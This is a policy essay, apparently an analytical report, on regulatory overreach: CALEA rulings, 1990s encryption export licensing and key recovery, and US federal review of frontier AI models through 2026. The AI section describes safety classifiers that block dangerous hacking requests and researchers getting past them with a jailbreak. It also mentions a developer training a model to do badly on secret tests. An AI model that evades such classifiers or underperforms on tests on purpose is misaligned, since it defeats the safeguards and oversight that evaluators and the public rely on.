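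Edwards had the stronger argument about the exemption, and the majority nearly conceded this by relying on *Chevron*. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have to decide for itself what an information service is. The replacement clause would still help the FCC because it expressly lets the agency make the finding. By the criteria for mission creep, the 2005 order is closer to an extension than critics of the punch list might expect, since Congress had foreseen new technology and the harm was still that police could not carry out lawful wiretaps on some suspects.

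The universities kept one protection, since the court confirmed that private networks remained exempt. The court refused to consider their fear that the FCC would later apply the mandate inside campus networks, because the FCC had not yet tried to.

### The network-security ruling

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, infiltrated at least eight American telecoms companies in a breach that became public in September 2024. According to the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the hackers also copied some information that police had requested under court orders. The FCC responded by invoking section 105 of CALEA, which requires a carrier to ensure that any interception "within its switching premises" starts only with lawful authority and the active involvement of an employee.

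On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, the FCC's Democratic majority ruled that section 105 obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. The FCC said carriers would probably violate the section unless they took basic precautions across the whole company, such as changing default passwords, requiring multifactor authentication and patching known flaws. The ruling took effect immediately, without prior public comment. National Law Review's *FCC Responds to Cybersecurity Threats with CALEA Ruling* (2025) described it as making CALEA a "hook" for further cybersecurity rules. The same day, the FCC proposed such rules for a much wider group that included broadcasters and satellite companies.

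The FCC had already used Section 105 in 2019 to help justify restrictions on subsidised equipment from suppliers it did not trust. That use stayed closer to the text, because the FCC feared that a supplier could secretly activate a tap inside a carrier's switching premises. In the 2025 ruling, the FCC used a law about police access to protect whole networks from foreign spies. There is a reasonable case that companies should guard the wiretap systems the law makes them build, but many of the required precautions had no particular connection to those systems.

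In November 2025 a Republican majority withdrew both the ruling and the proposal by two votes to one. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives three legal reasons. Section 105 covers switching premises, not entire networks. Most courts define interception as capturing a message in transit, which excludes stealing stored data. And CALEA lets the FCC enforce rules it has adopted, but not its interpretation of the statute alone. The majority preferred to rely on carriers' voluntary promises, which included faster patching and more sharing of threat information.

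In dissent, Anna Gomez wrote that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers. She argued that section 105 does impose a security duty and proposed refining the requirements through a bipartisan rulemaking, but the majority declined to start one. The majority's point about switching premises is hard to answer, but it rules out only the network-wide duty. A new rule requiring carriers to secure their switches and wiretap systems against hackers would have fit the statute's text much better.

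The withdrawal may itself have a legal defect. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (2026) that the withdrawal was a rule, so the FCC had to send it to Congress before it could take effect. The FCC had not sent it, arguing that it had merely decided a case and restored the earlier position. GAO disagreed because the decision set policy for every carrier.

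### Why some limits held

The encryption clause has probably lasted best because it depends on who supplied the encryption for a given message and whether the carrier can undo it. No official can set the clause aside by finding that the public interest requires something else. The design clause has also survived, although the FBI could pursue what it wanted by asking the FCC to require capabilities instead of specific designs.

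The industry largely kept control of its standards. When the FCC (2006) gave broadband companies until May 2007 to comply, it declined to intervene in their standards because nobody had filed a petition calling the existing ones deficient. The petition requirement did not stop the FBI's punch list, but it forced the FBI to argue its case in public, and the FCC rejected part of the list.

The information-services exemption was weak because the same definition also contained a replacement clause, which let the FCC extend the Act. The FCC saw an "irreconcilable tension" between the two and resolved it by reading the exemption narrowly. Its 2005 order would have been much harder to defend if the Act had barred the FCC from using the replacement clause to cover any part of an information service.

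The spending limit weakened as carriers replaced the equipment they had owned in 1995. In 2006 RCR Wireless reported that the FCC had decided carriers could not recover from the government the cost of reconfiguring their networks. Congress had also left enforcement orders to the courts, which could issue them only after finding that police had no reasonable alternative. In 2006 the FCC wrote CALEA's capability requirements into its own regulations so that it could enforce them itself, using a general rulemaking power that Congress had granted in the same Act.

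The limit "within its switching premises" held in 2025 only because control of the FCC changed. No court has ruled on the January interpretation, so a later majority could try to adopt it again, this time through a rulemaking with public comment.

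## Export licensing of encryption software

CALEA exempts telephone companies from having to unlock messages that their customers have encrypted, but export licensing had no such exemption. From 1996 to 1998 the Clinton administration used export licences to press software companies to build products that police could unlock, including products for the American market.

### Encryption as a munition

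For most of the twentieth century, encryption mainly protected the messages of soldiers, diplomats and spies. The United States put it on the Munitions List alongside weapons, so anyone who wanted to export an encryption product needed a licence from the State Department. The stated purpose was to keep strong ciphers from foreign adversaries. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could then keep reading their messages. Americans could buy, sell and use any encryption at home.

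The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) is the fullest public account of how the licensing worked. Thirteen of the 16 members of the committee that wrote it had security clearances. The committee found that the controls also served to give the government "a tool for monitoring and influencing the commercial development of cryptography".

The State Department reviewed applications case by case, and the NSA judged how each export would affect intelligence. The department had no deadline and could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest. It did not always give a reason, because the reason might be secret, and no court could review the decision.

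Officials told the committee that they approved nearly every application, usually within weeks. Companies replied that they had spent a long time negotiating changes with the NSA before applying, and that they did not apply if they expected a refusal. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had called approval a formality. As with the FDA's sixty-day clock, the official figures left out the time before an application counted as complete.

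The scope of the controls had already begun to grow. The State Department and the NSA claimed control over software that contained no encryption if users could plug encryption into it, though the regulations did not mention such products. The department also held up an export to an American bank's branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

Several companies spoke to the committee only in confidence because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next license application.

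### Why key length mattered

A key is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message. An attacker who knows the cipher can try every possible key, and each extra bit of key length doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

From 1992 the government made it easy to export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, if it used one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4. Officials sent the company a sample text and a key. The company encrypted the text with its product and returned the result, and the product passed if the result matched the known answer. The test was quick and checked only that the software used the approved cipher correctly. The conditions appeared in a State Department newsletter, so officials could change them without public comment. The committee found no analysis behind the choice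 of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days after searching a little more than half of the possibilities. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same, also in eight days, with a single $83,000 graphics computer.

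The government's standard for unclassified data, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56-bit keys. The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could attack it. Two years later, in July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine found the key after searching about a quarter of the possible keys.

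| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the 1996 graphics computer to try them all | Time for the EFF's 1998 machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,700 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | far longer than the age of the universe | far longer than the age of the universe |

These times are rough because they assume that each machine tests keys at the same speed for every cipher, and the EFF's machine could attack only DES. But they show why companies cared so much about a few extra bits of key length, and how a fixed technical threshold can become outdated within a few years.

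### The Clipper chip

The administration first tried to persuade the market to accept encryption that the government could unlock. In April 1993 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a "voluntary program" for secure telephones. The program relied on the Clipper chip, an NSA design that used a secret cipher with 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip and release the halves to investigators with legal authority to listen.

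The government hoped to create a market by buying the devices itself, and the White House directed the Attorney General to pay for some with money the Justice Department had seized as criminal assets. Few other customers wanted a telephone whose keys the government held. Outside experts could not check the secret cipher, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the government's access and still encrypt calls.

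Clipper failed mainly because nobody had to buy it. In August 1995 the administration offered to relax the export rules for software with keys of up to 64 bits, provided that an approved agent held a spare key. Industry did not like this offer much either, but unlike Clipper, it tied government access to a permission that companies needed.

### The key-recovery bargain

Vice President Al Gore announced a larger version on 1 October 1996. Licensing would move from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration is now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years if they committed to "key recovery", in which a trusted party keeps a means of unlocking a customer's data and gives it to the police when they have legal authority (BIS, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). Gore promised that Americans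 would remain free to use any encryption within the United States.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) set out the procedure:

1. The company submitted its 56-bit product for a one-time review of its strength.
2. Its senior managers sent a plan, with milestones, for developing and selling products with key recovery.
3. If the bureau accepted the plan, the company could export the 56-bit product for six months.
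4. Every six months the company reported its progress and asked for a renewal.
5. The permission ended on 31 December 1998, whatever the company had done.

The rule required that encryption in the products the government favored stay inoperable until officials could recover the key "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". Whoever held the keys had to produce them within two hours of a lawful request, and staff with access to them needed either a security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a good credit check.

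The review in step 1 tested the product the company wanted to export. The plan in step 2 concerned other products, which the company might not yet have designed. Requiring the plan was a leverage condition, and the government's internal papers explain its aim unusually clearly.

The proposal came from CIA director John Deutch. His *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (1996) and a longer memo he had sent four days earlier became public in 2000 through a freedom of information request. He told Clinton and Gore that there were no domestic controls on encryption and that "our principal lever is export controls". These would work because companies wanted to sell the same products worldwide. He had rejected mandatory key recovery because he believed that legislatures in the United States and abroad would not ban private encryption that lacked it. The administration thus used a licence condition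 to pursue an aim that it did not expect Congress to enact.

Other officials disagreed with Deutch from opposite directions. The Justice Department doubted that companies would keep their promises and wanted legislation to ban imports of encryption without key recovery, and perhaps its domestic manufacture and sale. The White House science office thought the government would find it hard to withdraw permission for 56-bit exports after two years. Gore asked for the six-month renewals to reduce the harm to law enforcement. A draft set of questions and answers included the question of whether it was fair to shut out a small firm that could not afford to develop key recovery. The answer was that every firm would have to submit a plan.

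### Limits that the President removed

The move to the Commerce Department should have narrowed the government's discretion. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the department had to decide applications within 120 days and could refuse them only on fairly specific grounds. It also had to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent product, since a ban achieves little if the buyer can get the product elsewhere.

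But the Act had lapsed in 1994, and the President kept its controls in force by declaring an emergency under the 1977 statute that the Supreme Court later read narrowly in *Learning Resources*. This let him keep the powers and drop some of the limits Congress had set. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) suspended the provisions on foreign availability for encryption because, he said, courts could not examine the question without exposing secrets. The order also listed promoting key recovery as a proper use of the controls, and gave the Justice Department a vote on the committees that reviewed licences.

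The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) also warned that encryption could go back on the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law that did not allow adequate controls. Deutch's memo explains that in practice he wanted the new law to restrict judicial review of export decisions, and that the State Department would regain control if it did not.

Judged by the criteria for mission creep, the bargain fails on authority and harm. Congress had not asked the President to promote key recovery, and the purpose had moved from foreign intelligence towards wiretaps by American police. The government's best defence is that the two harms overlap, because a foreign terrorist and an American drug dealer might use the same software. That is a fair reason to debate a new law, which the Justice Department wanted.

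Companies could refuse and still export 40-bit products or apply for individual licences. But 40-bit encryption was already discredited, and a rival with an approved plan would be selling 56-bit products abroad. Within eight months 37 companies had submitted plans. The government had approved 32 of them and rejected none, but only three products with key recovery had qualified for export. Companies evidently found it much easier to promise key recovery than to build it, as the Justice Department had expected.

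### What ended the bargain

The National Research Council had already recommended in May 1996 that the government progressively relax export controls without abolishing them. It said products with 56-bit DES should be easy to export, and it did not make any of its export control recommendations conditional on companies developing products with spare keys. Gore described his bargain as "broadly consistent" with the report, which was true of the key length but not of the spare-key condition.

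The committee also proposed deemed clearance, under which a company could go ahead with an export if the NSA had approved it and the State Department did not object within, for example, 14 days. The committee was probably also influential because its members with security clearances concluded that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without seeing secret information, which weakened the usual argument for leaving the matter to the NSA.

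Foreign competition was a growing worry. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption, and the committee agreed that most foreign products were specialised or poorly made. It estimated the affected market at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year, but the estimate was uncertain by a factor of more than 100. The stronger argument was that customers who built their systems around foreign software would be unlikely to switch back. Deutch had expected France to restrict imports, but in January 1999 it relaxed its rules on encryption.

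Members of Congress introduced bills to remove most of the export controls, but in September 1997 the House intelligence committee rewrote one to require that encryption sold in the United States give police immediate access to the plain text. This would have turned a rule about exports into a domestic ban on encryption without such access. The bill never reached a vote of the full House, and by 1999 a majority of House members were sponsoring a new version without the ban.

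The administration retreated in stages. In September 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed exports of any key length to banks in specified countries, without key recovery. The two-year bargain was due to end on 31 December 1998, after which the government had planned to stop exports of 56-bit products without key recovery. Instead, the Bureau published a rule that day that let companies export 56-bit products to most of the world after one review, and they no longer had to submit plans. The deadline probably helped, because it forced officials to decide whether to renew a failing policy.

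### Code as speech

The lawsuits asked whether the government could require a licence to publish a computer program. Officials controlled source code, the version that programmers write and read, on the theory that it was a working device. They let anyone export encryption code in a printed book but not on a disk. When Philip Karn, an engineer, asked about Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* and its companion disk, the State Department let him export only the book. The committee saw some logic in this distinction, since typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, but thought the controls looked "manifestly ridiculous" at such extremes.

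Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program and discuss it at open meetings. Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code was speech. The government moved encryption export licensing to the Commerce Department that December, but Bernstein amended his complaint and won again. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court in California upheld the second ruling two to one.

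The majority treated the licence as a prior restraint, a system that requires official permission before someone may speak. Such a system must have clear standards, a short time limit and prompt review by a court. The encryption rules had none of these. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and cases they referred to the President had no deadline. The dissenting judge thought that source code mainly makes a machine do something, and that a licence for it was therefore not aimed at speech.

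The court withdrew the ruling less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. By then the White House had announced that it would loosen the rules, and after they changed the court sent the case back without deciding it. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of prosecution.

The second ruling came too late to affect the policy. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the government may regulate what the code does if the regulation serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court left the trial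 judge to apply that test to the new rules. Together, the two cases made the licensing system legally risky, but neither established that the government could not license software.

### The one-time review of 2000

The new rules appeared in the Federal Register (2000) on 14 January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any strength to businesses and individuals in every country except seven that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. They first had to submit each product for a one-time technical review. If the government did not object within 30 days of receiving a complete application, the company could start exporting. Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits were no longer subject to this kind of control.

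Programmers who published source code openly only had to tell the government where to find it, while sales of some products to foreign governments still required a licence. The regime thus combined notification, deemed clearance and licensing, and reserved licensing, the strictest of the three, for the customers most like its original targets.

The 30-day clock worked better than the early FDA clock, partly because the review had a narrower purpose. Officials wanted to know how a product encrypted data, and a company could answer most of their questions with technical documents. An approval also covered later sales of the same product, so officials could not reopen the approval with each shipment to ask for something else.

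### Intelligence gained and security lost

The government's case for the controls was stronger than many of its critics admitted. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales in the mid-1990s, and few foreign companies offered ordinary office software with good encryption built in. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad, which kept more foreign traffic readable. Companies also showed the government how their products worked, and often shared the source code, which is useful to an agency that may later have to break them.

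Outsiders can't measure how much intelligence this produced. Most people abroad did not use encryption anyway, and Americans, who faced no restriction, did not use it much either. Major powers built their own ciphers, which American export rules could not affect. The controls were therefore most useful against smaller governments, criminals and careless users. The members who had seen secret evidence still wanted to keep some controls, mainly to give the agencies time to adapt.

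The export controls also weakened the encryption that Americans used, even though the licence was never meant to cover them. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but limited the version on its website to 40 bits because foreigners could download it. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default, although American customers could replace it. The FBI told the committee that the controls had probably held back sales of encryption to Americans, a benefit to an agency that worried about criminals using encryption at home.

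Some of the damage outlasted the rules. Software approved under the 40-bit rule could use keys of no more than 512 bits for the separate step in which two computers agree on a secret key. Many web servers still supported this weak option after 2000, mostly because nobody had removed it. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it and then break the connection with about $100 of rented computing. This attack, which they named FREAK, put American messages at risk 15 years after the government had dropped a limit meant to expose foreign ones.

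### What remains in 2026

The government loosened the review again in 2010, when it let companies classify most products themselves and send in an annual list instead of waiting 30 days for each one. In 2021 it let the makers of most mass-market components do the same, and stopped requiring notice of published source code that uses standard ciphers.

Encryption is still a controlled export. Companies must submit some products for the 30-day review, including powerful network equipment and source code that they keep private. They also send the NSA copies of their annual lists. They need a licence to sell the most sensitive products to many foreign governments, or to sell almost anything to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Encryption designed for military use remains on the Munitions List.

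The legal basis is firmer than it was in the 1990s. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced the emergency orders with a permanent statute, which the Commerce Department used to apply export controls to AI models in 2026. The Act exempts most of the department's export decisions from the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. A company that objects to a condition on its licence can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot make the usual claim that the decision was arbitrary.

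## Federal testing of frontier AI models in the United States, 2023 to 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the 2018 Act to impose a licence requirement on two AI models, and their developer, Anthropic, switched both off worldwide. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order that invited developers to submit frontier models for government review and expressly created no licensing requirement. Congress has never required these reviews, which grew out of agreements that companies signed voluntarily.

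### From a reporting duty to voluntary agreements

In his October 2023 order on the *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the results of their own safety tests. The order did not require these companies to get a licence. Its legal basis was open to dispute, because Congress had written the law with factories and materials in mind.

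The department also set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards for industry. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major models before and after release. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its testing and reporting requirements (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*), but the voluntary testing continued.

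In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. This nominally narrowed the center's scope, but no statute defined that scope, so a later secretary could widen it again just by announcing the change.

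### Political neutrality as a condition of purchase

A month later Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to keep out. A supplier that broke these terms could lose its contract and have to pay to replace the model.

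The order set terms for federal purchasing, so it was not creep in a testing mandate. The government may decide what it buys, and a company that dislikes the terms can give up federal sales and still release its model to everyone else. The order also acknowledged that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But it made federal officials responsible for assessing political slant, which is unrelated to weapons or hacking. If officials made neutrality a condition of release, that requirement would fail both the authority and the harm criteria.

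The government's roles as buyer and regulator can also overlap. In February 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Anthropic had tried to negotiate the terms for supplying AI for classified systems, and OpenAI signed its own contract the next day. The Center, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, thinks OpenAI drew a lesson from this. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic four months later, some observers suspected it was singling the company out, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

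### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Attackers could have used the same ability. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, for use in defence. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, it had found thousands of vulnerabilities.

The administration responded by expanding the voluntary tests. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements, and called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, although the reviews could affect how and when models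 reached the public.

Some officials went further and talked publicly of an "FDA for AI". According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House then invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, but cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against the order overnight. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order that cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30.

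Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a review works as follows:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
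4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order does not call for a decision at the end of the period, so a developer who hears nothing can proceed.

As written, the order is not mission creep. A president can invite companies to cooperate, the tests cover only cyber capabilities, and a company may decline. The fourth step does not fit with the others, because choosing who may use a product is not a way of testing it. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Taft, warned that participation in the voluntary framework might become an industry norm.

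Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers little protection, because it guides how officials read section 3 but does not stop a department from using its existing powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Nor does section 5 create a right to enforce the order in court. Both section 5 provisions appear in most executive orders, so they don't suggest bad faith, but they left the Commerce Department's export powers untouched.

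Lennett quotes critics on both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary status a "fiction" and feared that officials would extend their control to content. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to strengthen the country's cyber defences.

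### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners. Anthropic had already complied with the voluntary system. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

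At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

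The letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards prompted the letter.

Those safeguards rely partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic sets them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety. A jailbreak, a technique that defeats the classifiers, may therefore unlock only harmless requests. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful task, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a class of such tasks.

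Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts Amazon's technique in the mildest group. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Press reports made the technique sound more dangerous. According to the summary of them in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it gave access to abilities such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. The administration also maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

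Outsiders have heard mostly Anthropic's side of the technical dispute because the letter gave no details. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI considered the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to act within 90 minutes, though the intelligence agencies may have known of threats they couldn't share.

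Lutnick relented in two steps. On 26 June he let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", which made this access less secure than the six-month permissions that encryption companies received in 1996. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

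### What Anthropic promised

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It announced four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
- rapid notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, with advance copies of its threat reports
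- staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and joint research
- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic presents these as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals. But the company could hardly refuse to cooperate while its best products were offline, and in his 26 June letter Lutnick noted its commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" in the same passage that relaxed the licence.

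The first two commitments concern the danger that led to the directive, so they look like ordinary conditions of a safety review. Computing power for joint research is closer to a leverage condition, because nobody needs it to decide whether Fable 5 is safe. No export law entitles the Commerce Department to ask for it, but there is no public evidence that the department did.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different attacks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The companies have an interest in a scale that makes most jailbreaks look minor. But Lutnick had no published standard, and if he had used one like this, Anthropic could have disputed the score.

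### The legal basis for the directive

The Commerce Department can use an is-informed letter to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Just Security explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular buyers.

The letter to Anthropic relied on different provisions. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

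According to Mayer Brown, the letter was new in three ways. First, the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The closest precedent was a January 2025 rule on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Second, the department had never treated using a model over the internet as an export, and its advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. Third, the letter applied a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries to every foreigner. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also objects to extending the regulation beyond those countries, and adds that the letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

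The objection about remote access is probably the strongest. Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department this power, which suggests that the department lacked it. Courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that haven't passed, but after *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to defer to the department's new reading. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exemption for software that is already widely available. That argument seems less promising because, although the public could use Fable 5, Anthropic had never released its weights.

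On 18 June members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask the department whether it had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The department's natural reply is that interim controls and is-informed letters are meant for urgent cases, so they need no such review first. That argument is more persuasive for a shipment about to leave than for a worldwide restriction on a product that, by Anthropic's estimate, already had hundreds of millions of users.

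The directive's purpose was legitimate, since keeping hacking tools from foreign spies is a normal aim of export control, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave the department some basis for its fear. But the directive's authority was doubtful, and Anthropic had no way to refuse. The directive also reached far beyond its stated target, restricting what Americans could use, as export rules did in the 1990s when they led to weakened web browsers.

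Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. By withdrawing the controls a week after the 23 June filing, Lutnick gave the government an easy argument that the court had nothing left to decide.

### OpenAI's limited release and the August framework

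On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It had told the government who the partners were and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" because he had planned an open launch. The company described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that officials wanted only vetted partners to have access. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

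This went beyond the June order, which offers the government access before a developer shares a model with partners but does not provide for delaying the public release afterwards. The framework the order called for also did not exist yet. OpenAI could legally have launched as planned, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The episode resembles the FCC's "regulation by raised eyebrow", since there was no order that OpenAI could challenge. It meets the criteria for mission creep more clearly than the directive to Anthropic, which at least cited a law. Officials had no evident legal authority for their request, and OpenAI could not safely decline it. OpenAI may have been willing to wait, since it also wanted to settle how future releases would work. But it waited for approval, so the model would have stayed closed if officials had done nothing, as it would under a licensing requirement.

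The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. It does not plan to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The public and much of the industry still don't know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller developers are unhappy because they may be subject to rules that only their larger rivals have read.

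The June order allowed officials to classify the test. There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. But these reasons do not justify hiding the rules on how long a review may last or what the agencies may do with the results. If those rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has grown beyond cyber capabilities.

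### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress concludes from these events that the government now runs an unofficial licensing system. Adam Conner, its vice president for technology policy, writes that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one". He argues that officials decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it, and that companies comply because of the threat of another export directive. He finds critics across the political spectrum who agree.

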